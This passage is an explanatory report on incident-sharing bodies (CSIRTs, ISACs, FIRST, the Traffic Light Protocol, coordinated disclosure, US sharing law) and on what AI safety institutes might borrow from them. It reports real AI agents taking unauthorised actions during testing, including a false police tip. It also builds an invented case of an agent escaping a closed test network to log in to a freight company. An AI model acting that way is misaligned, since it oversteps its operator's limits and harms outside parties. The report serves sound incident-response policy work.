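# Information-sharing bodies for AI security: CSIRTs, ISACs, FIRST and the possible role of AI safety institutes

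## What are information-sharing bodies, and why compare AI safety institutes with them?

An information-sharing body is an organisation through which companies, public agencies or other groups warn one another about threats to their computer systems. There are such bodies for banks, hospitals, airlines, water companies and local governments. They exist because attackers reuse their work. Someone who has broken into one company through a flaw in a popular piece of remote-access software can try the next company with almost no extra effort. By then the first company may know details such as the address the attack came from, the file it left behind and the setting that let it in, but the second company won't know any of this unless someone shares it.

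AI developers now face their own version of the problem. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. Each concerned AI agents (models connected to software tools so that they can act as well as answer) that did something unauthorised during training or testing. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. The piece also puts the true number of incidents above 80, but that is a personal tally by someone in the security business. The delays are more telling, though they don't all have the same cause. A sharing body can help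 only after somebody has noticed an incident, so it would have done little about the 72-day delay in the Philadelphia case.

### The organisations

A computer security incident response team, or CSIRT, handles security incidents for a defined group of users, called its constituency, which may be a single company, a university or a whole country. Many of these teams call themselves CERTs, and a national team may use another name, such as "national cybersecurity center", as *Enabling the Sustainability and Success*, a guide for national teams, notes. The CSIRT Services Framework, a standard description of the work, ranks accepting incident reports as a team's most important task, according to the text reproduced by MISP, an open-source threat-sharing project. FIRST (2019), which publishes the framework, does not expect any team to offer every service in it.

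FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, is the global membership association for such teams. When a bank's server is compromised, the bank's response team may trace the attack to a machine in another country. It then needs a counterpart there that it can trust, and FIRST is one place where the two teams may already have met.

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a membership organisation, usually for one industry, that collects, analyses and passes on threat information. The first ISACs formed in the United States in 1999, after the federal government asked each critical sector to set one up. An ISAC mainly tells its members what has been happening to other members, whereas a CSIRT mainly handles incidents within its constituency.

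An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain, Japan and the United States each have one. The US body was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Recent federal documents call it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new wording comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order did not change which systems are covered, so "SI agents" in a US document means AI agents.

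Testing models may not be the same kind of work as passing on warnings, and the US institute may not be in good shape to do either. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a wire story of 8 November, describes a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Discussions of AI incidents often conflate information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, tried to distinguish them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The table condenses that comparison.

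| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Several ways at once | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
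| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

The first two columns also differ in obligation. Companies usually share information by choice and report it because a law or an order requires them to, although the Forum acknowledges that a company may also report voluntarily. Sharing therefore depends on trust in a way that reporting does not, because a company will stop being candid if it expects a penalty or a lawsuit as a result.

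An invented case shows how all three work. Suppose a developer, Alder, is testing an agent on hacking exercises inside a closed network. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a monitor flags traffic leaving that network. The server from which the agent downloads software packages turns out to also forward requests to the open internet, and the agent has used it, along with a password it found online, to log in to a machine at a freight company.

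Alder's engineers stop the run, close the route, save the logs and telephone the freight company, whose staff change the password and look for anything the agent altered. This is incident response, and the worst is over by Sunday night. Incident reporting follows on Tuesday, when Alder's lawyers, having concluded that the event meets the legal definition of a reportable incident, file a notice with the designated authority. In it they give the time, the known effects and the steps taken so far, and state that nobody yet knows why the monitor was slow.

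On Wednesday Alder writes to the other developers in its information-sharing group to explain that the package server leaks in its default configuration and how to test for the leak. A second developer, Birch, runs the test and finds the same leak. No agent has gone through it, so Birch has had a near miss, which is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Birch also finds a second leak that Alder had overlooked, and shares this in its reply.

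Birch was warned only because of Wednesday's message. The response helped the freight company and the notice informed the authority, but neither reached the next organisation in line. The authority could have warned Birch if it had already arranged for staff who could understand the notice, a list of whom to call and legal permission to warn them.

The Forum draws four lessons from the distinction. Near misses should be shared voluntarily, because a legal duty broad enough to cover them would produce so many trivial reports that the serious ones would be hard to find. Joining a sharing group should not trigger a duty to report, because members would then have a reason to share less. Reporting deadlines should not assume that the company already knows the root cause. Finally, a law that requires companies to report does not give anyone the capacity to act on the reports.

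The first three of these would also reduce the burden on the Forum's members, the companies that would have to file. That is no reason to reject them, and the worry that members would share less seems plausible, but a regulator might well set the threshold between a near miss and a reportable incident lower than the industry would. The point about capacity holds regardless of who makes it, because in the hypothetical case even an on-time notice to an authority with nobody on duty would have made no difference.

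### Three meanings of "AI security"

"AI security" covers at least three problems, and a body set up to handle one may be of little use for another.

Some people use "AI security" to mean protection against attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model's weights (the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves), corrupting its training data, or finding a jailbreak, an input that gets past its safeguards. Others mean protection against attacks carried out with AI, such as fraudulent emails tailored to each recipient or automated searches for flaws in other people's software. The same system can be both a target and a tool. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a slide deck from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists AI as the victim or target of an incident and also as a deceiver. Attackers can use it for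 more effective phishing, and defenders can use it as a honeypot, a decoy that lures attackers in.

The third, newer meaning is harmful actions that AI systems take without being instructed to. The US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which looks after civilian cyber defence, gave it an official definition in October 2026. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator has set, whether those limits define the task or keep humans in charge. The incident counts whether or not it affects an outside party. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

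The agencies compare this with the older legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as on that Saturday morning, when Alder had a control incident and the freight company had a cybersecurity incident. But an agent may also make an unauthorised payment, move machinery or contact strangers, and there may be no break-in for a conventional response team to investigate.

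An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. Suppose that Alder's agent had read a web page on which an attacker had hidden the words "log in to this freight company". That is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that the model processes. The agencies would treat the resulting break-in as instructed and group it with attacks on AI systems, although the freight company would have suffered the same break-in. The author in TechRadar calls this a blind spot, and for the freight company it is one. The distinction is still useful to Alder, because screening out hostile text and keeping an agent inside its limits require different fixes. Birch would also want to know which of the two to work on.

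NIST seems to be arriving at a similar division in its general guidance. In May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's summary of the event, covers attacks that target AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency may split its standard incident-response guide, with one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible second part for the rest. NIST seems surer of the first part, which has long practice behind it.

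The October practices also don't fit neatly into the Forum's columns. According to The Vanguard USA's summary, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers at the reporting stage should make whatever reports the law requires, including those to CISA, and should also voluntarily tell CAISI and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. These voluntary disclosures go from company to government, as reports do, but no law requires them, and they include events too small to trigger a legal duty. At least on paper, then, one AI safety institute, CAISI, already receives something between reporting and sharing.

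### Where the comparison came from

The idea of borrowing from ISACs is older than any AI safety institute. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) drew on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017. Its research questions included what the benefits and limitations of existing ISACs had been, and whether elements of such models would be useful to AI. It also mentioned Information Sharing and Analysis Organizations (ISAOs), which do similar work but aren't tied to a single critical industry.

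Brundage and colleagues had in mind something rather different from Alder's message to Birch. ISAC members tell one another about attacks, whereas this group would mostly share capabilities and research results. A developer that had built something hazardous, such as a system that lent itself to automated hacking, would show it only to organisations that met certain criteria. Those might be established security routines, or consent to random inspection by other members or by an agency the group had agreed on. The members would study the system or result together and publish it if they concluded that wider release would do no harm. Brundage and colleagues hoped this would keep part of the benefit of open research, where many people can examine a problem, with less of the risk. They called ISACs only "somewhat analogous" and left open how to judge who is trustworthy, what exactly to share,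 and what would make rivals want to take part.

Elsewhere in the same appendix, they asked whether AI needed a norm, like the one in software, for disclosing flaws privately before publishing them. If so, they asked, whom should the finder notify, and how much notice should they give? They also asked what "patching" would mean for an AI system.

The 2018 report covered only deliberate harm, in which a person or organisation uses or compromises an AI system to undermine someone else's security. It left unintended harm to the separate literature on AI safety, so its question about ISACs did not cover an agent that breaks into a freight company without being instructed to. Whether the ISAC model also suits such cases needs a separate argument.

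Since then, several parties have begun to address the gap. The Forum's members have had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), directs NIST, "including CAISI", to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards and response frameworks take account of AI. Japan AISI has gone further and written its own response framework, *AI-IRS*. It is based on the premise that incidents are inevitable and that existing frameworks do not adequately deal with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe or abnormal behaviour that nobody can control.

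Responding to incidents at any hour takes much more than writing a framework for responders. Somebody has to receive and check reports, warn others who are exposed, get the flaw fixed, help the victim, and decide who may know what in the meantime. In computer security, no single organisation does all of this. It is still an open question which of these functions AI needs and who could perform each one. The candidates are an AI safety institute, an industry group like the Forum, an existing CSIRT or ISAC, or a new body.

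## How do incident response teams and FIRST work?

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) onto the internet, which then had about 60,000 computers. It copied itself onto the same machines so many times that thousands became too slow to use. Within a day or so, people at several universities worked out how to stop it, but they had trouble telling anyone because many sites had cut their network connections to protect themselves and couldn't receive email.

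Weeks later, Carnegie Mellon University opened the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) with funding from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. William Scherlis, recalling 1988 in Communications of the ACM, says the plan was to create a venue where institutions could safely share things they might not want to make public. The founders expected many more such centres. The Department of Energy opened one on 1 February 1989 to handle incidents across the department at any hour, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), which hosted it.

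In October 1989 the WANK worm (short for Worms Against Nuclear Killers) spread through a network that NASA and the Energy Department used. Several response teams existed by then, but they struggled to work together. FIRST's history of itself attributes this to differences in language, time zone and convention. Each team also had its own funding, reporting lines and users. FIRST began in 1990 to try to make it easier for teams to work together.

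### What a team may do, and for whom

Before a response team starts work, someone has to decide whom it serves (its constituency) and what it may do to their computers. In its rules for admitting teams, FIRST (2023) distinguishes between a team's mandate, authority and responsibility. The mandate is the assignment the team's upper management has given it, authority is what the team may do towards its constituency, and responsibility is what the constituency can expect from the team. For example, a university's team that serves all staff and students might have a clear responsibility to deal with break-ins but lack the authority to unplug a professor's server.

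Teams differ mostly in their constituencies. A company team looks after the company's own systems. A national team serves a country, or at least its government and essential services. In Britain this is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which absorbed two earlier teams, according to BCS, the British professional body for computing. A product security incident response team (PSIRT) works for a manufacturer and handles flaws in its products, so it protects customers whose machines it can't work on directly. A coordinating team such as CERT/CC has even less control because it neither makes the faulty product nor runs the affected computers, so it gets the people who do to talk to one another.

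FIRST's *Computer Security Incident Response Team (CSIRT) Services Framework* (2019) divides a team's possible work into five areas, with 21 services between them.

| Service area | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Event management | Watches logs and alarms and works out which ones matter |
| Incident management | Accepts reports, analyses incidents and the files that attackers leave behind, helps with containment and recovery, coordinates with outsiders, supports managers in a crisis |
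| Vulnerability management | Looks for flaws, takes in reports of them, coordinates the fix and the disclosure |
| Situational awareness | Gathers data on threats, puts it together and tells the constituency |
| Knowledge transfer | Raises awareness, trains people, runs exercises, advises on technical and policy questions |

An ordinary case uses most of these. Suppose a university librarian reports to the university's response team that her account has been sending emails she didn't write. The team records the report, checks that the account belongs to its constituency and tells her that somebody is working on it. The log-in records show that someone used her password from abroad at 3 a.m., and that the same IP address was used to log in to eleven other accounts and a file server in the chemistry department, so the team now has a much larger incident than the librarian reported.

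An analyst finds an unfamiliar program on the chemistry server, runs a copy on an isolated machine, and sees that it collects passwords. The team has the authority to lock the twelve accounts and does so at once. The server is recording an experiment and belongs to the department, so the team can only ask for it to be disconnected. The head of chemistry agrees to disconnect it two hours later. Engineers then wipe the server and restore it from a backup made before the intruder arrived. To choose that backup, they need to know when the intruder arrived, which is a good reason not to skip the analysis in the rush to get everything running again.

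Meanwhile, the team wants to know who else the intruder has attacked. The address belongs to a hosting company in Brazil, where the team has no contacts, so they look up Brazil's national incident response team and write to it. They also send other universities a warning with the address and a fingerprint of the program. Two weeks later, everyone involved reviews the incident. They find that the twelve accounts had no second log-in step, nobody was monitoring the chemistry server, and the two-hour delay was too long. The university fixes the first two problems and addresses the delay by giving the team authority to disconnect any machine in an emergency.

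The university can't control how quickly Brazil replies. SIM3, the maturity model FIRST uses to assess teams, sets a minimum expectation that a person will react within two working days when another team writes. FIRST does not require teams to reach any particular level on response time for admission. Many teams answer much faster, but a body that needed a guaranteed reply within the hour would have to put that requirement in writing separately.

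### How far a warning may travel

If the university's message to its neighbours leaks, the intruder could change his address and program, or a journalist could report the incident before the university has told its students. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) lets the sender mark a message with a short label for how widely the recipient may share it. Responders had used versions of it for nearly two decades (CISA, 2023), but FIRST published its first standard version only in 2016. The current version, TLP 2.0, dates from August 2022. It replaced the label WHITE with CLEAR and added a stricter form of AMBER.

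| Label | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients, such as the people present at a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People inside the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and those of the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, through channels that the public can't see |
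| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The university would probably choose AMBER for the address and the fingerprint, because its neighbours need to give them to whoever runs their firewalls. It might use RED for a call about which students' files the intruder had opened. A recipient who wants to share the information more widely than the label allows has to ask the sender first, and the sender may add further conditions.

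FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines its terms broadly. An "organisation" can mean all the members of an information-sharing body, and the "clients" of a national team include its stakeholders and constituents. The protocol could therefore allow a national team to share an AMBER message with a very large number of people, and a sender who doesn't want that has to say so.

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) isn't legally binding. FIRST states that it is not a formal classification scheme and that its labels are not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws. A public agency may therefore be legally required to release a document marked TLP:RED. Private parties follow the labels mostly because a team caught ignoring them will stop receiving messages. That seems to work fairly well among people who expect to need one another again soon, but I would not expect it to deter a stranger.

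### Disclosing a flaw

A warning about an attack should go out quickly, but a public warning about a flaw in a widely used product helps attackers at least as much as defenders until there is a fix. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the product's makers therefore learn of the flaw privately, and the public learns of it later, on a date the makers know in advance.

Suppose a researcher finds that a free software library for unpacking compressed files has a flaw that lets an attacker run their own code. Printers, home routers and a hospital imaging system contain the library. She writes to the volunteer who maintains it and gets no reply, so on 1 March she sends a report to CERT/CC. The following steps apply CERT/CC's guide to coordination to her case.

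1. CERT/CC analyses the report and tries to verify it. It may decline a perfectly valid one because the flaw is minor or because it lacks the staff. It accepts hers.
2. On 4 March it contacts the maintainer and the three manufacturers through VINCE, its online platform for handling such cases. It also plans a publication date, typically 45 days away.
3. The maintainer, who ignored one email from a stranger, answers this one and writes a patch. The printer company tests it. The router company finds that its product never uses the faulty function. The hospital supplier does not reply.
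4. CERT/CC and the maintainer get the patch privately to the manufacturers that need it, so that they can prepare their own updates.
5. The flaw receives a CVE number, an identifier that lets everyone be sure they are discussing the same flaw. A manufacturer can assign the number if it belongs to the CVE programme as a numbering authority. Here several products are involved and it isn't clear whose job it is, so CERT/CC does it.
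6. A week or two before publication, CERT/CC shows a draft of its advisory, called a Vulnerability Note, to the researcher and the manufacturers for comment.
7. In mid-April CERT/CC publishes the note, and the others usually publish advisories of their own. The CVE record goes to the public CVE list and from there to the US National Vulnerability Database.

VINCE, CERT/CC's online coordination platform, matters most in the middle of this process. According to CERT/CC's *General Policy Questions*, manufacturers need an account to see the reports that CERT/CC shares or take part in the coordination, and researchers need one to write to the manufacturers there. Those with accounts can work on the case in one place, where CERT/CC controls who has access. CERT/CC promises users a response within three days. Some flaws in AI software now go through the same process.

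The exact deadline is a little unclear. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* counts the 45 days from the initial report, which gives 15 April, while the coordination guide counts from the first attempt to contact the manufacturer, which gives 18 April. The difference won't often matter, since the date is negotiable. CERT/CC may publish early if someone begins to exploit the flaw in March, and it will allow longer if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

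The deadline puts the hospitals at risk, though, because their supplier has done nothing and attackers will learn on publication day about a vulnerability that the hospitals can't fix. *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* (Menke, 2000) reported that CERT/CC adopted the rule in October 2000 and that it applied from the start whether or not a patch was ready. CERT/CC defends the rule by arguing that secrecy doesn't last. Other people find the same flaws, and researchers who see no responsible route to publication often feel that they have to publish on their own to make the manufacturer act. CERT/CC also rejects a shorter deadline, because 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet.

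This is a judgement about how people behave, and it could be wrong in a particular case. But without a publication date, the hospital supplier would have even less reason to answer. Once the hospitals know, they can at least take the imaging system off the open network. If the main manufacturer stays silent, CERT/CC also tries to reach manufacturers further down the supply chain before it publishes. It may warn critical infrastructure sites early if it believes they are at risk.

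CERT/CC can't force the researcher or the manufacturers to cooperate. It decides what to publish on its own site, but the researcher still owns her finding, and CERT/CC acknowledges that she may disclose it whenever she likes. The manufacturers can refuse to write a patch. The process works because CERT/CC will eventually publish, and because most of the people involved would rather have a say in how the flaw is disclosed.

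### Getting into FIRST

The university team that wrote to Brazil was relying on a stranger to be competent and discreet. FIRST exists largely to help response teams know each other a little better. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of the field, explains why this was hard. It describes a tight-knit community of response teams that struggled to keep up with attacks but could not easily trust newcomers.

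A team that wants full membership first has to find two existing members to sponsor it, and the main sponsor should come from outside the candidate's parent organisation. The candidate then scores itself against SIM3. Eleven of the model's parameters are compulsory, including the mandate, constituency, authority and responsibility described above. Next, the main sponsor spends about a day reviewing the team's procedures, tools and premises, in person or by video but not by telephone. Both sponsors write letters of support. FIRST's secretariat checks the file, a membership committee reviews it, existing members have about two weeks to object, and the board votes. FIRST estimates that the whole process takes seven months.

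That is slow, and it doesn't produce trust by itself. FIRST says in its instructions for the visit that it establishes only that a team meets some minimum requirements, and that trust "may develop with time and through interaction". Most of FIRST's activity gives people occasions to interact, through mailing lists, training, working groups and meetings. About 700 people attended its annual conference in Denver in June 2026. Its working groups also maintain shared tools, including TLP and EPSS, a score that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a given flaw.

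FIRST's member teams "work together voluntarily", in its own words, and each still answers to the bank, ministry or university that pays for it. FIRST could not have ordered the Brazilian team to reply or the chemistry department to unplug its server. Few governments would let their national team join an association that could command it, and companies would have similar worries, though a stronger FIRST might look attractive in a crisis. Members also have some control over the leadership. FIRST reported that in June 2026 they voted down a proposal that needed a two-thirds majority and would have shrunk the board and lengthened its terms.

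FIRST's voluntary model has attracted members. FIRST (2017) counted 387 teams in 83 countries. By March 2026 there were more than 837 teams, along with 204 liaisons (mostly individuals) and four associates, in 115 countries, according to SecurityBrief UK. Members include government bodies such as CISA and companies such as Google, Airbus and Samsung (SecurityBrief US, *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence*, 2026). The annual fee for a team rises from $2,800 to $3,000 in 2027. Growth makes confidential sharing harder, because nobody can know 837 teams personally and a secret is hard to keep on a mailing list with that many readers. Sensitive exchanges are therefore likely to happen in smaller groups.

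FIRST's recent work on AI has mostly concerned AI's effect on ordinary computer security. In June 2026 it forecast about 66,000 new CVE entries for the year (a companion post gave about 68,000). By then the count was running 46% above its February forecast, and FIRST attributed this to AI and to growth in the CVE system, which now has more than 500 numbering authorities. It also found that the exploitable risk had stayed flat, so the increase means more work for people who sort flaws but not necessarily more danger. The extra work is still a problem for a coordinator that already declines valid reports for lack of time.

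In the same period, a FIRST working group on policy published a brief on AI. The group warns against treating this as a problem only of frontier models, since their capabilities will soon be widely available. It expects the worst effects on small businesses and underfunded services that can barely afford security now. FIRST has also planned a technical meeting on AI in attack and defence, to be held in Amsterdam in March 2027. The announced topics include malware written with language models, prompt injection, corrupted models and forensics in AI systems. The list does not include agents that break out of a test without being instructed to, though a speaker could presumably propose the topic.

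### A network founded in law

The European Union has built something similar by legislation. The NIS2 directive of 2022 requires every member state to designate at least one CSIRT. These teams must have, among other things, secure premises and enough staff to be available at all times. The CSIRTs network consists of representatives of the national teams and of CERT-EU, which serves the EU's own institutions. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, provides the secretariat, and the European Commission attends as an observer.

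A national team belongs to this network because its government has designated it, and it needs no sponsor. Every country is therefore represented, but the other teams can't turn a weak team away. The directive tries to address this weakness by requiring the teams to meet common standards and by providing for voluntary peer reviews between states.

The network's members exchange information about incidents, near misses, threats and flaws. If an incident has hit one country, its team can ask the others to discuss a joint response and, where possible, carry one out. The law doesn't let the network direct a national team, and it doesn't oblige a state to supply information whose disclosure would harm its essential security interests. It does ensure that each national team exists, has a budget and staff to answer calls, and is on the other members' lists. FIRST can ask for these things only from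 teams that want to join.

NIS2 also requires each state to name one of its teams as a coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. The coordinator can act as a trusted intermediary between the finder of a flaw and the manufacturer, much as CERT/CC does, and help negotiate the publication date. When European teams work with national teams elsewhere, the directive requires their governments to support the exchange of information with suitable protocols, including TLP. TLP is a voluntary convention among responders, and its inclusion in EU law is a fairly good sign that they were already using it.

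### How neutral can a response team be?

All of this assumes that a team which receives a warning will use it for defence. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts proposed a norm to support this. It says that states should not knowingly harm the information systems of another state's authorised emergency response teams, or use their own authorised teams for malicious international activity. The two parts depend on each other, because if states used response teams as cover for attacks, other states would treat the teams as targets and nobody would send them honest reports. The UN General Assembly called on states to follow the group's recommendations, but the norm is voluntary and no court enforces it.

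Institutional ties can strain the assumption even when nobody breaks the norm. Britain's NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which may have its own uses for unfixed flaws. Being part of GCHQ gives the NCSC access to expertise it could hardly get otherwise, but it also gives foreign manufacturers a reason to hesitate before reporting flaws to it. CERT/CC raises a milder form of this concern, since US government agencies have funded it from the beginning and its disclosure policy allows it to tell its sponsors about flaws before publication. Those early warnings may serve defence, but outsiders cannot easily check how sponsors use them.

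FIRST has publicly departed from its neutrality twice. In September 2019, it suspended the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. The United States had placed Huawei on its Entity List that May, which restricted the company's access to American technology, and FIRST is a US corporation whose members exchange technical details in private. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FIRST suspended all member teams from Russia and Belarus.

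There is a good case for both decisions. An association that breaks the law of the country where it is incorporated won't last long, and a Ukrainian team could hardly be candid on a mailing list with teams from the state that was attacking it. But networks in many countries still used Huawei equipment, whose flaws needed fixing, and criminals still used servers in Russia to attack people elsewhere. A team that needed help with either problem had lost one of the usual ways to find it, though it could still telephone a counterpart it already knew if the law and its own management allowed the call.

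## How do ISACs work, and what legal protection do they need?

In May 1998 President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), which dealt with attacks on systems the country depends on, such as banking, electricity and telecommunications. Private companies ran most of these systems, so the government could not protect them by instructing only its own staff. The directive required officials to "strongly encourage" the owners to create an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). The center would gather reports from companies, remove identifying details and send the useful information to industry and government. The companies would design it themselves, though the directive suggested borrowing from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The directive described one national center, but each industry built its own.

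The financial industry set up the first ISAC, FS-ISAC, in 1999. It now has thousands of members, including banks, insurers and payment companies, in more than 70 countries. Members pay an annual fee that rises with the size of the firm. In return they get alerts, analysis, exercises and a way to reach one another's security staff.

In May 2000 the financial sector's ISAC learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did, but it did not alert federal agencies directly. The virus went on to infect an estimated 10% of internet-connected devices. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes the failure to alert agencies to the legal risks that discouraged sharing at the time. A simpler explanation may be that an ISAC works for its members, and outsiders get a warning only if someone has arranged for it.

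### One indicator, from one bank to the others

Suppose an accounts clerk at a regional bank opens an email attachment that looks like an invoice. Security software on her laptop detects a new program that contacts an unfamiliar web domain, billing-update.example, every ten minutes. The bank's security analyst disconnects the laptop and finds the same email in eleven other inboxes. He has two indicators, the domain and the file's fingerprint, and he sends both to FS-ISAC with a short account of how the email fooled the clerk. FS-ISAC lets members report anonymously, and he does so because the bank is still working out whether it has lost any customer data.

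An analyst at FS-ISAC checks the report before passing it on. She mainly needs to know whether the domain belongs to the attacker or to an innocent company whose website the attacker has hijacked. If it belonged to a payroll service, an alert could lead hundreds of banks to block their own payroll. Somebody registered this domain four days ago, and two other members have seen it too. She writes an alert for people to read and a second version for machines.

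The machine-readable version uses STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format for describing threats. A STIX record for the domain would contain roughly the following.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Pattern | A connection to the domain billing-update.example |
| Period of validity | From Tuesday at 10 a.m. for two weeks |
| Confidence | 85 out of 100 |
| Marking | TLP:AMBER |
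| Linked records | The program that uses the domain, the fake-invoice technique, a suggested defence |

STIX only describes the threat, so FS-ISAC delivers the record using TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information), a set of rules by which one computer requests such records from another over an encrypted web connection. FS-ISAC puts the record in a collection on its TAXII server. Every few minutes, software at a second bank logs in and downloads anything new. It passes the record to the bank's email filter and firewall, which start blocking the domain, perhaps before anyone there has read the alert. When the fake invoice arrives at 3 p.m., the filter stops it. The second bank can then send back a record of the sighting, so the others know the attack is still going on.

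By Thursday the attacker has registered another domain for a few dollars. The record has an expiry date for this reason, and the written account of the email may be more useful than the indicator. A bank that knows the invoices imitate a particular supplier can warn its clerks even if the domain changes.

The federal government runs a similar exchange called Automated Indicator Sharing. To join, an organisation signs an agreement, sets up a client server and connects it to its security equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The exchange can carry indicators in both directions, but it mostly distributes those that government agencies supply, so being connected evidently isn't enough to make companies contribute.

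### Anonymity, and a wall between sharing and enforcement

When a report is anonymous, other members can't judge how competent the source is or call with questions, so they have to rely on FS-ISAC's analysts. Anonymity also works best in a large group, such as thousands of financial firms, where "a regional bank" doesn't identify anyone. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a description of the training set-up in which an agent misbehaved might identify the company even without its name.

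Electricity companies have a more awkward problem because their centre, E-ISAC, is part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which also enforces mandatory reliability and security standards for the grid and can fine companies that violate them. For example, a utility might find that an intruder got into a control network through an account that the standards required it to close months ago. Other utilities need to hear about the intruder at once, but the warning would go to the organisation that could fine the utility for leaving the account open.

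NERC keeps the two functions apart. Its rules forbid E-ISAC staff to tell enforcement staff about possible violations they come across in their work. The utility's warning therefore shouldn't start an enforcement case, though enforcement staff may still discover the open account in an audit of their own.

NERC's standards also require utilities to report certain incidents to E-ISAC, so one centre can evidently handle both mandatory and voluntary reporting. But voluntary reporting depends on members believing in a separation that they can't easily check. An AI safety institute inside a department that also regulated AI developers would face the same difficulty.

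### Who pays

E-ISAC's funding is unusually secure because it comes from charges that NERC levies on the electricity industry with federal approval. MS-ISAC serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments, including small towns and school districts that may have one IT employee or none. It relied for years on federal funding, but CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, cut part of this in March 2025. CISA's agreement with the Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs MS-ISAC, ended on 30 September 2025, and the centre began charging for membership.

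A large state can afford the fees, but a small town may well drop out. The town then stops receiving warnings, and the other members lose its reports. Federal funding had avoided this problem, but a single decision in Washington could end it. An AI centre that served hospitals or schools as well as rich developers would have to choose between fees and public money, with the same weaknesses, or combine the two.

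Industries are still forming new ISACs. The telecom industry launched the C2 ISAC in May 2026, although a federal coordinating centre had served as the industry's ISAC since 2000. Companies can start an ISAC without permission from Congress, but they need members willing to pay, competent analysts, confidentiality rules and, because the members are often competitors, good legal advice.

### What the lawyers worry about

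Before 2015, a company that told others about a weakness in its systems risked exposing proprietary information to competitors, attracting antitrust scrutiny or being sued by its shareholders, according to CNAS.

Antitrust law matters here because competitors who exchange information in private may be fixing prices. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce that law, issued a joint statement that it should not prevent legitimate cybersecurity sharing. They reasoned that threat information is usually technical and very different from prices, output or business plans. A bank that learns the domain used in the fake invoice, for example, learns nothing about what another bank will charge for a mortgage. In a doubtful case, the agencies would look at why the companies were sharing, what they shared and whether it was likely to harm competition.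 But the statement only explained how these two federal agencies would approach the question, and a state or a private company could still sue.

Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called CISA 2015 and distinct from the agency CISA. The law allows companies to share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with one another and with the government for a cybersecurity purpose. The table shows the main protections and their limits.

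| Risk | Protection under the 2015 Act | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sues the company for sharing | The company is not liable if it followed the Act | When sharing with the federal government, it generally has to use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) |
| Antitrust action | Companies may exchange indicators, defensive measures and related help | Prices, customer lists and competitive plans get no protection |
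| A public-records request | Federal and state disclosure laws do not apply | The information must fall under the Act |
| A regulator uses the information against the company | Agencies may not use it to regulate the company's lawful activities | They may use evidence from elsewhere |
| Loss of trade secrets or legal privilege | Sharing with the government waives neither | The company has to mark information as proprietary |

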